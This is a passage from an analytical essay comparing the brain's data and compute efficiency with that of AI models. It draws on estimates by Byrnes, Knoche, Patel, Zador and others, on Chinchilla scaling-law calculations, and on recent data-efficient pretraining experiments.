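Byrnes believes the true figure is at or below the bottom of these estimates. In 2023 he gave a 75% chance that a human-level AI could run at human speed on a single gaming PC with an Nvidia RTX 4090, a graphics card capable of 8.3 × 10¹³ FLOP per second. By "human-level" he meant able to do science as well as the mathematician John von Neumann, and he allowed engineers about three years after the first such system was built to make the software efficient.

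Byrnes starts from Carlsmith's spike count and lowers it. He thinks 10¹⁴ synapses is a much better estimate than 10¹⁵, because the higher figure comes from treating too many neurons as large cortical cells, which have unusually many synapses. He also prefers a firing rate near 0.1 spikes per second, and allows one FLOP per spike where Carlsmith allows up to 100. His estimate is 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP per second.

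Byrnes then argues that engineers could do much better than that, since they would copy the brain's algorithm and not its neurons. A laptop multiplies two numbers almost instantly, but takes vastly longer if it has to simulate every transistor in a pocket calculator doing the multiplication. He also points to the Super Nintendo, a 1990 games console that ran at about 3 megahertz. A programmer struggled to get an exact emulator to run at full speed on a 3-gigahertz PC, while less accurate emulators had played the same games on 25-megahertz PCs in the 1990s. He guesses that copying the brain's algorithm might reduce the compute needed by a factor of 100, but says he gives no justification for the number.

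His claim about training depends heavily on this hundredfold saving. Raising a 20-year-old engineer takes about 20 times as much brain activity as a year of the engineer's work, and he expects a similar ratio for brain-like AI. The writer Holden Karnofsky had suggested a ratio of several hundred million for today's language models. Even at the lower ratio, training could take a long time. If the brain does 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, one RTX 4090 would need about 24 years to do as much computing as a brain does by age 20. With the hundredfold saving, it would need about three months.

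The console example shows that such savings are possible. But the programmers who achieved them knew what the console's chips did and could check whether the games still worked. Nobody understands the cortex that well, so the factor of 100 is a guess about savings that depend on a discovery nobody has made yet.

Other objections concern the hardware. A commenter on *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* pointed out that the card reaches its top speed only in dense matrix multiplication, where it works through every number in a large block. The brain's activity is sparse. If synapses receive at most one spike a second on average, no more than about one in a thousand is active in any given millisecond. A card that processed all of them would do nearly all its arithmetic on zeros. Avoiding this would require an algorithm that gets the same results from dense arithmetic, or chips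 built for sparse arithmetic.

Memory may be a tighter limit than speed. Byrnes first estimated that an adult brain stores no more than about 10 gigabytes, which would fit on the card. A reader reminded him of people with extraordinary memories, such as Kim Peek, who reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books. Byrnes raised his limit to 100 gigabytes, about four times the card's memory, but kept his main conclusion. Jacob Cannell, who commented on a draft, argued that training would take around 1,000 GPUs because of memory. Byrnes lowered his probabilities slightly in response.

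Knoche also replies that one GPU falls short of the compute needed for training by a factor of at least a thousand. He argues that AI systems that learn from little experience by practising inside a learned simulation have done so only in narrow settings such as video games, and that a system that had to learn language, physics, social life and the use of tools this way would need far more compute. He is much less sure about running a finished system, which he thinks might fit on a consumer GPU even if its training did not.

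Knoche doesn't calculate the factor of a thousand or say how long the GPU would run. An RTX 4090 running for a year would deliver at most 2.6 × 10²¹ FLOP, and a thousand times that is 2.6 × 10²⁴. This is well above what Byrnes expects, but less than GPT-4 used and only a few times the middle estimate for a brain's lifetime. So someone could accept Knoche's minimum and still believe the brain needs less compute than today's models, though Knoche himself expects human-like learning to need more.

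Byrnes answered that he expects AI to need little compute mainly because of his estimate of how much computing the brain does, and that people's sample efficiency was never his main reason. His argument therefore depends again on evidence about neurons, which is the weakest evidence here. His figure of 10¹⁴ FLOP per second for running a human-level system is a reasonable reading of that evidence and lies inside Carlsmith's range. Training such a system in a few months on the same card requires the further hundredfold saving, for which there is no evidence yet.

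### Energy

Scientists can measure the brain's energy use, which is about 20 watts, or about 3.5 megawatt-hours over 20 years. People often compare this with the electricity a data centre uses to train a model, which is much higher.

Most of the difference in that comparison may come from hardware. Recent AI chips do roughly 10¹² FLOP per joule at full speed. At that rate, GPT-4's training compute would need about 5,600 megawatt-hours, or 1,600 times the brain's total, before counting cooling and idle time. If the brain does 10¹⁵ FLOP per second on 20 watts, it does 5 × 10¹³ FLOP per joule, 50 times as many as the chip. On these figures, better hardware accounts for a factor of 50, and doing fewer operations for the remaining factor of 32.

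The estimate of the brain's speed changes how much of its 1,600-fold energy advantage comes from efficient hardware and how much from doing fewer operations, but the total stays the same. At 10¹³ FLOP per second, the brain's hardware is half as efficient as the chip, and it uses less energy only because it does 3,200 times fewer operations than GPT-4 needed. At 10¹⁷, its hardware is 5,000 times more efficient than the chip, and it does three times as many operations as GPT-4 needed. We therefore can't tell from the energy advantage whether the brain has a better learning algorithm.

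The brain probably has some advantage in hardware. A synapse both stores information and computes with it, while a GPU has to keep fetching numbers from separate memory. By Cannell's figures, GPUs in 2022 could do about a thousand low-precision operations in the time it took to fetch one byte. An AI company that copied the brain's algorithm perfectly would still have to run it on chips like these.

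### How the compute gap compares with the data gap

Estimates of how many words a child has heard by about age 13 differ by a factor of ten, but even by the highest estimate, a model is trained on 15,000 times as much text. Carlsmith's range of estimates for the brain's computing speed by itself spans a factor of 10,000, and at the middle of that range, the brain uses only 20 times less compute than GPT-4.

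If that middle figure is 20 times too low, the brain has no advantage over GPT-4, and Carlsmith's range easily allows for that. The figure would have to be 500 times too low to eliminate the advantage over Grok 4, which is beyond the top of his range, though he doesn't rule it out. The word count would have to be wrong by a factor more than a thousand times larger than the whole spread of published estimates to close the gap in text. Both comparisons use raw totals, and what a child takes in through the senses complicates the data comparison, but the first step of the argument from the brain is still much safer as a claim about words than about compute. The brain probably needs less compute than the largest models, but the evidence isn't enough to tell whether it needs five times less or fifty thousand times less.

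## Did evolution do the training in advance?

The totals for words and compute start at birth. But a newborn's brain has already been shaped by hundreds of millions of years of evolution, while a language model starts from random numbers. Perhaps evolution did the equivalent of pretraining, the first and broadest stage of a model's training. If so, a human lifetime should be compared with the much smaller job of adapting a trained model to something new.

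A learner's prior is whatever it brings to a task before seeing that task's data. With a good prior, a few examples can be enough. An adult's prior is partly inherited and partly learned earlier in life. The totals already include earlier learning, such as what a ten-year-old learned as a toddler, so they leave out only the inherited part. The objection therefore holds only if people inherited much of what they know before starting a new task, rather than learning it earlier in life.

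### What people bring to a new game

In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (2018), Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues measured how much people rely on what they already know. They built a platform game in which the player must fetch a key and reach a door while avoiding spikes and an angry creature. Nobody told the players the goal. The researchers then made versions that hid or changed some of the clues, and recruited 120 new people online to play each one.

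| Change to the game | Average time (minutes) | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Climbing a ladder takes an unusual series of key presses | 3.6 | 6 |
| Objects and ladders appear as plain coloured blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Textures fill the empty space and hide where one can walk or climb | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| Dangers look like treats, and the key and door look like dangers | 6.1 | 13.7 |
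| Textures fill the empty space, and no two platforms or ladders look alike | 7.6 | 14.8 |
| Objects appear as plain blocks among many decoy blocks | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| All these visual clues about objects disappear together | 20 | 40 |

Rotating the game so that things fell sideways, or reversing the arrow keys, raised the time to about 3 minutes. In the hardest version in the table, players wandered almost at random, and many said they could finish only by memorising the route. So many gave up that the researchers had to raise the pay, and the 20-minute average may therefore understate the difficulty.

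To check whether the redrawn games were simply harder to see, Dubey and colleagues ran a reinforcement learning agent, which learns by trial and error from rewards, on smaller versions. Hiding what the objects were, or where one could walk, made no significant difference to the agent. It slowed down only when similar things stopped looking alike, probably because its type of network has a built-in bias towards visual similarity.

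People were still much faster than the agent. In a simpler game, they needed about 3,000 key inputs, or just under a minute of play, while the agent needed 4 million. At that rate, 20 minutes of the hardest version takes roughly 60,000 inputs, still far fewer than the agent needed for the easier game. As Knoche points out, these players could still use a lot of other knowledge, such as how to find their way around a space and the expectation that objects persist. The researchers themselves struggled to finish the game when they also reversed gravity and scrambled the keys, even though they had played an earlier version hundreds of times.

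A commenter on Knoche's essay mentioned a study in which researchers wrote general ideas about objects, physics, agents and goals into a program by hand. The program then learned Atari-style games almost as efficiently as people. Byrnes objected that it wasn't a deep network, so it doesn't show what deep learning can do. The result still suggests that a good prior can account for much of the efficiency people credit to a superior learning algorithm.

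But people learn much of this prior knowledge after birth, including that keys open doors. According to the developmental research that Dubey and colleagues review, two-month-olds already expect objects to move as connected wholes, and babies start to group things by similarity at three to five months. But they don't recognise individual objects quickly and accurately until 18 to 24 months, and they can't tell a step they can walk down from a cliff until about 18 months. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that prior knowledge makes people quick, but much weaker evidence that they inherit that knowledge. Still, hiding the clues that rely on the earliest of these abilities slowed players the most, so inheritance could matter a good deal.

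### How much fits in a genome

Patel answers the evolution objection by arguing that the genome is too small to hold a pretrained network. The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs. Each is one of four possibilities and so takes two bits to record, which means the whole genome holds at most 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes. Patel gives 3 gigabytes, which would be right if each base pair took a full byte, but the difference hardly affects his argument. He puts the leading models at roughly 5 trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, that is 5 terabytes, or nearly 7,000 times what the genome can hold, and much of the genome has nothing to do with the brain.

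The neuroscientist Anthony Zador makes a similar calculation for the brain's wiring in *A critique of pure learning* (2019), starting from 10¹¹ neurons and 10¹⁴ connections. Picking out one neuron among 10¹¹ takes about 37 bits, so a list of where every connection goes would take 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits. That is about 600,000 times the human genome's capacity, even without recording how strong each connection is. The genome of the roundworm *C. elegans*, by contrast, can hold about 200 million bits, far more than the roughly 90,000 needed for a table showing which of the worm's 302 neurons connect to which.

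So people can't inherit a list of their synapses, but they might inherit a compressed version, since a short rule can describe a very large network. For example, the rule "connect each neuron to its four nearest neighbours" is enough to wire a grid of any size. The genome argument therefore depends on how much skill can remain after that much compression.

### The genomic bottleneck

Zador thinks animals inherit a lot of skill. A colt can walk within hours, and spiders can hunt from birth. Deer mice raised by foster mothers of another species still dig the kind of burrow their biological parents dug. He argues that most animal behaviour comes from inherited wiring rather than clever learning, and that this wiring also lets animals learn quickly. He calls the genome's limited capacity a "genomic bottleneck" and suspects it helps, because the genome has room only for fairly general rules. If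 he is right, the second step of the argument from the brain is wrong, or at least incomplete, because people would owe much of their efficiency to the wiring they inherit.

Shuvaev, Lachi, Zador and colleagues (2024) tested the idea on artificial networks in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*. They gave each unit in a large network a label of ones and zeros. A second, much smaller network, representing the genome, reads the labels of two units and outputs the strength of the connection between them. The researchers trained the large network briefly, trained the small one to reproduce its connections, rebuilt the large network from the small one, and repeated this hundreds of times.

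On handwritten digits, the large network had 636,010 parameters and the small one had 1,973, a 322-fold compression. Before any further training, the large network rebuilt from the small one recognised 94% of digits, compared with about 98% for full training without compression and 10% for guessing. With 1,038-fold compression, the rebuilt network recognised 79%. In BeamRider, a shooting game, compression of about 3,500-fold barely reduced performance.

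That isn't so far from the 7,000-fold compression needed to fit a 5-terabyte model into a genome. So the size argument is weaker than it looks for simple skills, which may need only a few regular patterns of connection. It is much stronger for the knowledge stored in a language model, because no short rule generates case law or the vocabulary of Dutch.

The second result is more of a problem for the evolution objection, because the network inherited a head start but not a better way of learning. On a harder task, recognising colour photographs, the rebuilt network started at 76% accuracy after 92-fold compression, but from there it learned no faster than a network with random initial settings did once it reached the same accuracy. The Transmitter's *What the brain can teach artificial neural networks* suggests that a genomic bottleneck could help artificial networks learn from far less data,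 and some of the other tests offer limited support. When the researchers reused only the first layer of the photograph network for reading house numbers, the compressed version reached 50% accuracy in 3.2 passes over the data, compared with 4.8 for an ordinary copy. A simulated cheetah also adapted to stronger gravity faster after compression. But a network that had inherited the ability to read digits learned to recognise clothes slightly more slowly than one that had inherited nothing.

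Even so, Grimmer points out in *Evolutionary Meta-Learning in Neural Networks as a Neutral Testing Ground* that networks start from nothing because engineers chose to train them that way, so their success is not evidence of how much human knowledge is innate.

Innate wiring might still explain why children learn rare grammar that small language models don't. A tendency to form questions by sentence structure rather than word order is a small bias that could easily fit in a genome. Zador suggests that inherited circuits in the brain's language areas may let children pick up the words and syntax of their own language quickly. But evolution had little time to prepare anything specific to language. Zador writes that the cortex already had its basic organisation about 100 million years ago, while modern humans are only a few hundred thousand years old, and he sees no evidence that the human brain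 uses any fundamental principle that a mouse brain lacks.

### Innate rewards

A small genome could also carry instructions about what to learn. Adam Marblestone, who runs Convergent Research, argued this in Patel's interview *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain*. AI developers usually choose a simple objective, such as predicting the next token, but Marblestone suspects that evolution built many specific ones, which train different parts of the brain at different stages of development. Patel remarked that a reward function, which defines such an objective, can be a single line of code, so a genome could hold a thousand of them.

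Genes can't refer to things a person will only learn about later. Marblestone borrows a solution to this problem from Byrnes, who divides the brain into a learning subsystem, which includes the cortex, and a mostly hardwired steering subsystem, which includes the brainstem and hypothalamus. When something small and dark runs towards you, crude innate detectors make you flinch, and the flinch counts as a punishment. Meanwhile, a circuit in the learning subsystem learns to predict the flinch from whatever the cortex is representing at the time. After a while, the word "spider" alone sets off the prediction. In this way, a simple inherited reaction becomes attached to ideas that the genes couldn't refer to.

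Some evidence supports parts of this. In *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, an essay for the magazine Asterisk, Marblestone cites a 2023 mouse study by Fei Chen and colleagues that found a disproportionate share of the brain's cell types in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. He would expect this if evolution put most of its detailed instructions there, because innate circuits need special cell types for the right neurons to find each other. But these regions also control breathing, hunger and body temperature, and many of the cell types may exist for those functions.

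Marblestone also describes a 2012 computer model by Ullman, Harari and Dorfman, which shows how one innate signal could save a learner a lot of data. The model first detects when one thing makes another move, and labels the mover as a likely hand. If it can also detect faces, it can then work out where people are looking by assuming that eyes tend to follow hands. It needs no human-labeled images. This shows that the method can work, but not that babies use it. Marblestone calls his emphasis on objectives a "personal hunch".

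According to Knoche, the best evidence in AI comes from curiosity. Some Atari games give so few rewards that ordinary agents almost never come across one. Agent57, which also got rewards for reaching unfamiliar situations, beat the standard human score on all 57 games in the usual test set. So the right reward can make such games learnable, although an agent may still need far more play than a person does. Knoche adds that the more specialised human drives could be hard to recreate, because evolution needed so many lifetimes to shape them.

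Marblestone relies on Byrnes's theory, but Byrnes seems to think that rewards explain much less of the gap. Knoche reads him as attributing the gap mainly to an undiscovered form of model-based reinforcement learning, in which a learner predicts its environment and uses the predictions to plan. Byrnes's *"Learning from scratch" in the brain*, last revised in January 2026, proposes that more than 90% of the brain, including the whole cortex, starts without useful knowledge and has to acquire it.

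Marblestone and Byrnes disagree about what makes the brain efficient, but both think that most knowledge comes from learning within a lifetime. If either is right, evolution supplied a good learning setup, not a pretrained network. AI researchers also design learning setups, so they could look for one like the brain's, and the evolution objection would no longer explain away the gap in efficiency between brains and AI.

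### What evolution's computation tells us

Evolution needed an enormous number of trials to produce this setup. Zador refers to "quadrillions of individuals" over hundreds of millions of years. In a 2020 draft report for Open Philanthropy on forecasting advanced AI, Ajeya Cotra estimated that all the nervous systems in our evolutionary history did about 10⁴¹ FLOP of computation, roughly 200 trillion times the training compute of Grok 4. If that computation counts toward the brain's total, the brain's advantage in compute disappears.

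But children inherit the result of evolution in a genome of less than a gigabyte, and then learn using one lifetime of computation. Similarly, GPT-4's training compute doesn't include the decades of research that led to the transformer. Engineers who already had the brain's learning algorithm would need the computation of one lifetime, but not the computation evolution used to find the algorithm.

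Cotra's figure does bear on the last step of the argument from the brain, that researchers can find the algorithm. Finding it by blind trial and error might take a hopeless amount of computation, but 10⁴¹ is a poor guide to how much an intelligent search would need. Most of that computation went on ordinary animal life, such as finding food and escaping predators. Evolution also can't work out which change to a genome would help, whereas engineers can test one part of a design at a time. They can also use gradients, which show how to adjust each parameter to reduce the error. Shuvaev and colleagues used them to get useful compressed networks in a few hundred rounds.

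### Learning to drive

Driving is a useful test because cars are too recent for evolution to have prepared anyone for them. Patel says a teenager can learn to drive with about 20 hours of practice, and others say 30. Knoche reports that Waymo's cars have driven about 200 million miles on public roads without a driver, and that Tesla's customers have driven 10 billion miles with its supervised self-driving software.

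Knoche answers that the teenager has already had almost two decades of training in how the world works. Patel accepts that those years might count, but says the companies have still needed 1,000 to 10,000 times as much data. As a rough check, sixteen years at 16 waking hours a day is about 93,000 hours. The table converts the cars' miles to hours at an average of 30 miles an hour.

| Miles driven | Hours of driving | Compared with 20 hours of practice | Compared with 16 years awake |
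|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, 200 million | 6.7 million | 330,000 times as many | 70 times as many |
| Tesla, 10 billion | 330 million | 17 million times as many | 3,600 times as many |

Tesla's miles fall within Patel's range, while Waymo's are well below it. But neither figure counts training data, since a company need not train on every mile its cars cover, and Waymo also trains on billions of simulated miles. Counting the teenager's earlier life, very little of which was about driving, shrinks the gap by a factor of more than 4,000 but still leaves a sizeable one.

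Byrnes agrees that it's unfair to compare a person's 30 hours of driving practice with all of Waymo's data. He suggests a fairer test, in which a general learning algorithm spends the equivalent of 18 years exploring virtual worlds, watching videos and reading, and then gets 30 hours in real cars. He says no existing algorithm would then drive as well as a person, and that if one could, somebody would have used it, because that would have been far easier than what Waymo and Tesla did.

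Knoche gives a 60% chance that a much larger version of an existing game-playing system could learn to drive as well as a human from about two years of varied driving. Even if the system drove day and night, that would be only about 17,500 hours, less than a fifth of the teenager's waking life. But the system would need over a thousand times the memory of Tesla's current in-car computer, which has 16 gigabytes. That is enough for at most 32 billion parameters at four bits each. The brain has about 3,000 times as many synapses. Current self-driving systems may therefore need so many miles of training partly because their networks have to fit in the car's computer.

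Nobody has run either experiment, and Knoche concedes that a few algorithmic ideas are still missing. The driving example therefore supports the argument from the brain, but much less strongly than the contrast between 20 hours and 10 billion miles suggests.

### Testing the objection on trained models

If people learn quickly because they start with a good prior, then pretrained AI models should learn quickly too, and in some ways they do. Knoche notes that a leading language model can often pick up a new notation from one example, or use unfamiliar software correctly after reading its documentation once. It does this using what is in the prompt, without any change to its parameters.

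Knoche also points to ARC-AGI, a series of tests in which the solver has to work out unfamiliar rules from very little information. He takes the past two years' results as a sign that, as models' prior knowledge gets richer, they need less data to learn a new abstract pattern, approaching the amount a person needs. A commenter on his essay added that people's priors, especially visual ones, help them with even these abstract puzzles, so comparing models with people may make the models look like slower learners than they are.

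Learning within the prompt therefore suggests that a strong prior can make a network learn quickly. But a model's prior comes from an enormous amount of training data. This doesn't explain why people can build a strong prior from so much less, with only a genome and one lifetime of experience.

Patel thinks that even trained models learn new skills inefficiently. AI companies pay specialists to produce examples and explain their reasoning so that models can learn to turn old documents into polished Word files, draft securities filings and write market research. He says each skill takes at least hundreds of experts, whereas someone who already has an education doesn't need 100 professors to learn another programming language. A student might try a textbook problem once or twice, while a common training method has the model attempt each task hundreds or thousands of times. He also says a person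 can learn to operate an unfamiliar robot arm remotely within hours, but millions of hours of recorded demonstrations haven't been enough to teach AI systems complex, open-ended physical work.

Patel's examples show how much data companies buy, which may be more than their models need. A company with millions of customers has good reason to pay for another thousand examples if they make its model slightly more reliable. Patel also doesn't compare a model and a person learning the same skill to the same standard. But if pretraining did for a model what evolution and childhood do for a person, a few good examples should usually be enough to teach it a lasting skill. Suppliers of expert data earn billions of dollars a year, which suggests that a few examples often aren't enough.

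## Can larger networks and more computation per example close the data gap?

If people learn most of what they know after birth, the size of the brain might explain how they do it from so little data. Larger networks usually need less data to reach a given loss, and the brain has many more synapses than any language model has parameters. Perhaps the brain is an enormous network that gets very little training and uses no learning method that AI researchers lack.

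Patel compares the brain's 100 trillion synapses with about 5 trillion parameters in a leading model, which makes the brain 20 times larger. Knoche uses 150 trillion synapses and a rumoured 10 trillion parameters for Anthropic's Claude Mythos, a ratio of 15. He says evolution might favour a larger network because an animal can't gather more data than its lifetime allows, but it can grow more synapses if it finds enough food to run them. A company with a fixed compute budget has to divide it between a bigger network and more data. By age 12, a child has heard roughly one word for every million synapses, while the rule of thumb for language models is 20 tokens per parameter.

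Byrnes accepts that this explanation is coherent but doesn't believe it. He points out that people keep learning throughout life, that they plan with a model of their environment, and that the circuits of the cortex look nothing like the layers of a transformer. These differences are real, but network size could still account for much of the data gap. To find out, we need to know how much less data a larger network needs.

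### Is a synapse worth one parameter?

Nobody knows how many parameters a synapse is worth. The number could be more than one if neurons do useful computation in their dendrites, or less than one if, as Byrnes argues, much of the brain's biological detail doesn't help it compute.

An image-recognition network can apply one edge detector to every part of a picture, while the brain needs a separate copy for each part of the visual field. These copies inflate the brain's synapse count, though Knoche thinks the effect is small because the early visual areas hold only a few percent of the brain's synapses. The count is also uncertain, and it is probably higher in infancy than in adulthood.

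The brain's effective size could easily be ten times larger or smaller than 100 trillion parameters. We don't need to know the exact size to find an upper limit on how much data a larger network could save, because we can suppose that the network is infinitely large.

### What an infinitely large network would save

The Chinchilla scaling law, L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b, adds a penalty for limited size to a penalty for limited data. Patel uses it to argue that even infinitely many parameters would reduce the data a model needs only about tenfold. Here is the calculation, starting from a model that divides its compute between size and data in the best way:

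1. Training compute is about 6 × N × D, so at a fixed budget, 1% more parameters means 1% fewer tokens. The extra parameters lower the size penalty by a percent of itself, and the lost tokens raise the data penalty by b percent of itself. At the best split these changes cancel, so a × A/N^a = b × B/D^b.
2. The size penalty is therefore b/a times the data penalty, and the two together come to (1 + b/a) × B/D^b.
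3. With infinitely many parameters, the size penalty disappears. The loss stays the same if the data penalty grows to fill its place. If d is the smaller number of tokens, B/d^b = (1 + b/a) × B/D^b.
4. B cancels, and the saving is D/d = (1 + b/a)^(1/b).

The exponents published in 2022 are 0.34 for parameters (a) and 0.28 for data (b), so 1 + b/a is 1.82. Raising that to the power 1/0.28 gives 8.5, so an infinitely large network would need 8.5 times less data than the original model. This is close to Patel's figure.

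The 2022 exponents contain an error. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the original training runs from the positions and colours of dots in a published chart and fitted the formula again. They found that the program used for the original fit had stopped too early, and that rounding had made the published numbers worse. Their exponents are 0.348 and 0.366, which reduce the saving to 7.1. Changing either exponent by its standard error keeps the saving between 6.6 and 7.8. The constants A and B also changed, B by a factor of five, but they don't affect the result.

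The saving is so small because the two penalties are about equal at the best split, so removing one allows the other only to double. With exponents this size, doubling the data penalty means using about seven to twelve times less data. A thousandfold saving would require both exponents to be about 0.1.

The brain is finite in size. With the 2024 exponents, a network 20 times the best size would reduce the data needed by only a factor of about four.

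A model that is too small for its data gains more from being made larger. Companies often train small models on far more text than the best split would give them, because small models are cheaper to run. For example, a model with 7.5 billion parameters might be trained on 15 trillion tokens, or 2,000 per parameter. By the 2024 fit, an infinitely large network could match it with about 170 times less data. Size could therefore plausibly explain part of the gap in driving, where the network has to fit in the car. But the infinite network would still need nearly 90 billion tokens, several hundred times what a 12-year-old has heard.

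### Why the formula could be wrong about brains

All of this assumes that the formula holds for a network with a million parameters per token. The models used to fit it had 70 million to 16 billion parameters and trained on 5 to 500 billion tokens. Besiroglu and colleagues left out five runs because the formula described them badly. These runs had the fewest tokens per parameter, less than 0.4, and their losses were up to 70% higher than those of other models with similar compute. A child's ratio of words to synapses is hundreds of thousands of times lower still.

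The formula also assumes that the benefit of more parameters doesn't depend on the amount of data. In *Skaling*, Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026) tested this on two large sets of training runs, one from the earlier Farseer project and one of their own. Increasing model size and data together lowered the loss more than their separate effects would predict, and the formula's errors were largest where size and data were most out of balance. They got better predictions by raising the sum of the two penalties to a power k, with k between 0.31 and 0.45 on their main data.

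This correction doesn't rescue the size hypothesis. Since k applies to the whole sum, two models with the same loss still have the same sum, and the saving is still (1 + b/a)^(1/b). Only the fitted exponents change:

| Training runs and formula | Exponent for parameters | Exponent for data | Data saved by an infinite network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla, 2022 fit | 0.34 | 0.28 | 8.5 times |
| Chinchilla, 2024 fit | 0.348 | 0.366 | 7.1 times |
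| Farseer, simple sum | 0.27 | 0.24 | 14 times |
| Farseer, with k | 0.32 | 0.39 | 7.7 times |
| Meta's own runs, simple sum | 0.34 | 0.31 | 8.1 times |
| Meta's own runs, with k | 0.73 | 0.63 | 2.7 times |

Even a good fit may extrapolate badly. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) took four published sets of training runs and searched for different constants that matched each set at least as well as the standard fit. They then used these fits to predict models trained with up to 300 times more compute. Equally good fits gave estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss that differed by a factor of 14 to 146, depending on the dataset. These predictions were for models trained at the usual 20 tokens per parameter, not at the brain's ratio.

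Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, go further and recommend dropping the formula. They find that it often fits much worse than other methods and has little theoretical support. By contrast, *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* altered the original analysis in several ways and confirmed its advice. But that advice concerns how to divide a compute budget, so it offers little evidence about a network as lopsided as the brain.

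The formula doesn't appear to support the idea that size alone explains the gap, but it can't rule it out either. One of Knoche's readers expects hardware that can handle quadrillion-parameter models to be widely available in three to five years, which would allow a more direct test. Researchers have tried something similar on a small scale by giving large networks very little text.

### Getting more out of the same text

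The simplest way to use more compute on scarce data is to train on it repeatedly. Knoche reports that making up to four passes over a text lowers the loss almost as much as training on the same total number of tokens of new text. This saves data but not compute, because the model still processes as many tokens. After too many passes, the model starts to memorise its training text and gets worse at predicting other text.

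Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, looked for the best model they could train on 200 million tokens of web text if compute didn't matter. With standard settings, making the network bigger soon stopped helping. A 1.4-billion-parameter model did worse than a 600-million-parameter one, even after they tuned the number of passes over the data for each.

The remedy was weight decay, which pulls every parameter slightly towards zero during training and so discourages memorising. The largest models needed about 30 times the usual amount. With that change, the loss fell steadily as the network grew, even at 140 times the normal ratio of parameters to tokens. It fell much faster than the Chinchilla formula predicts, with an exponent for size of about 1 instead of 0.34. But it was approaching a limit of 3.43, so an infinitely large network would not have done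 much better than the largest one trained.

They got below that limit by training several networks separately and averaging their predictions, a method called ensembling. Each network started from different random settings and saw the text in a different order. An ensemble of three 300-million-parameter models had a lower loss than they predicted for a single model of infinite size.

| Method | Estimated lowest loss | Data saving if size is unlimited | Saving measured directly |
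|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training, best settings | 3.75 | | |
| One model, heavy weight decay | 3.43 | 2.29 times | 2.09 times, with 1.4 billion parameters |
| Ensemble, with both the models and their number growing | 3.17 | 5.17 times | 3.75 times, with five such models |

The savings are relative to standard training that already repeats its data, so they would be larger against a single pass. They stayed roughly constant when Kim and colleagues increased the text to 1.6 billion tokens. If that continues, a method that needs a fifth of the data in a small experiment will need about a fifth at any scale, so scaling it up won't close the data gap with people.

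These results also show that the number of parameters is not all that matters. In one experiment, a 300-million-parameter model generated text, and a new model of the same size trained on a mixture of that text and the original training data. With more computation but no more parameters, the new model matched the limit for a single infinitely large network.

The method can also look much better than this. Kim and colleagues gave a Llama model with 3 billion parameters further training in mathematics. Together, eight copies trained on 4 billion tokens averaged 40.6% on three tests, while a single model trained on 73 billion tokens averaged 39.2%, which they describe as a 17.5-fold saving in data. However, they tuned the training settings for the eight copies but took the single model's settings from an earlier paper. Both also started from a model already trained on trillions of tokens.

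A public competition has since pushed this approach further. The NanoGPT Slowrun gives entrants 100 million tokens of web text, close to the amount of language a 12-year-old has heard, and doesn't limit compute. The entry with the lowest loss on new text wins. To work out how much data an entry saves, the organisers compare its loss with a reference curve for ordinary models trained on more text. The appendix to *q0* (2026), a paper that uses the same amount of data as the competition, gives the reference loss as 4.73 at 100 million tokens, 3.05 at a billion and 2.91 at 1.8 billion.

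According to a summary of Q Labs' *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026), an ensemble of 1.8-billion-parameter models trained on 100 million tokens matched the reference for a billion tokens in March 2026, after a few weeks of work. The ensemble had 18 billion parameters in total, 3,600 times as many as the rule of thumb recommends for 100 million tokens. The tenfold saving in data therefore took at least 3,600 times the computation per token that a model of the recommended size would use.

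Tenfold is more than the factor of 7 or 8.5 that the scaling law allows for a network of infinite size. Both figures can be right because the formula describes a single network making one pass over its data, and an ensemble learns in a different way. So the tenfold limit Patel calculated applies only to making standard models bigger, not to other uses of extra compute.

Some of the extra compute may be unnecessary. In *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents*, Chen, Vegesna and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer on ten passes over 100 million tokens. It ran its middle layers several times for each token, which added computation without adding parameters, and it memorised less as a result. It needed 2.2 times less compute to match the best loss of a well-tuned standard transformer, but the method doesn't reduce the amount of text needed.

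### Making new training data

Another approach is to generate more text from the existing text. Knoche describes a method by Yang and colleagues (2025) called synthetic bootstrapped pretraining. It finds pairs of similar documents in the training text and trains a model to write one document of a pair given the other. That model then writes new documents based on the rest of the text, and the final model trains on the old and new documents together.

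The idea is that two articles about the same subject are related in ways that ordinary training misses, because it treats every document separately. Yang and colleagues tested models with 3 and 6 billion parameters, using up to a trillion training tokens. Their method beat simple repetition, and at best its gain on question-answering tests was about 60% of that of a comparison model with 20 times as much distinct text. The saving in data must therefore be less than 20-fold, but it can't be calculated as 60% of 20, because returns diminish as text is added. The method also needs compute to find the pairs, train the extra model and write the documents.

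Lee and colleagues (2026) found a method that saves both data and compute. Before any language training, they trained a transformer on cellular automata, which are grids of cells that change step by step according to a simple rule. Each example used a different random rule, so the model had to infer the rule from the first few steps to predict the next ones. They threw out patterns that were too regular or too chaotic.

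After about 160 million tokens of this, the model learned from ordinary text 1.4 to 1.6 times faster, and its final loss was up to about 0.06 lower. Warming up on ten times as many tokens of web text helped less. Most of the benefit disappeared when Lee and colleagues reset the attention layers, the part of a transformer that relates each token to the ones before it. So the automata probably taught the model to look for patterns in its context, which also helps with language. This is a small piece of evidence that a good prior can come from something much simpler than the data it later helps with.

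### Practising in imagination

People learn games and physical skills, as well as language, from far less experience than most AI systems need. By Knoche's calculation, DeepMind's AlphaStar learned to play the strategy game StarCraft II at a high level from about 18 years of recorded human games and 13,300 years of play against itself. A person can become competitive in less than a year.

AlphaStar learned from the games it played. A system that uses model-based reinforcement learning can also practise on experiences it predicts, and it can generate many of these from one real experience.

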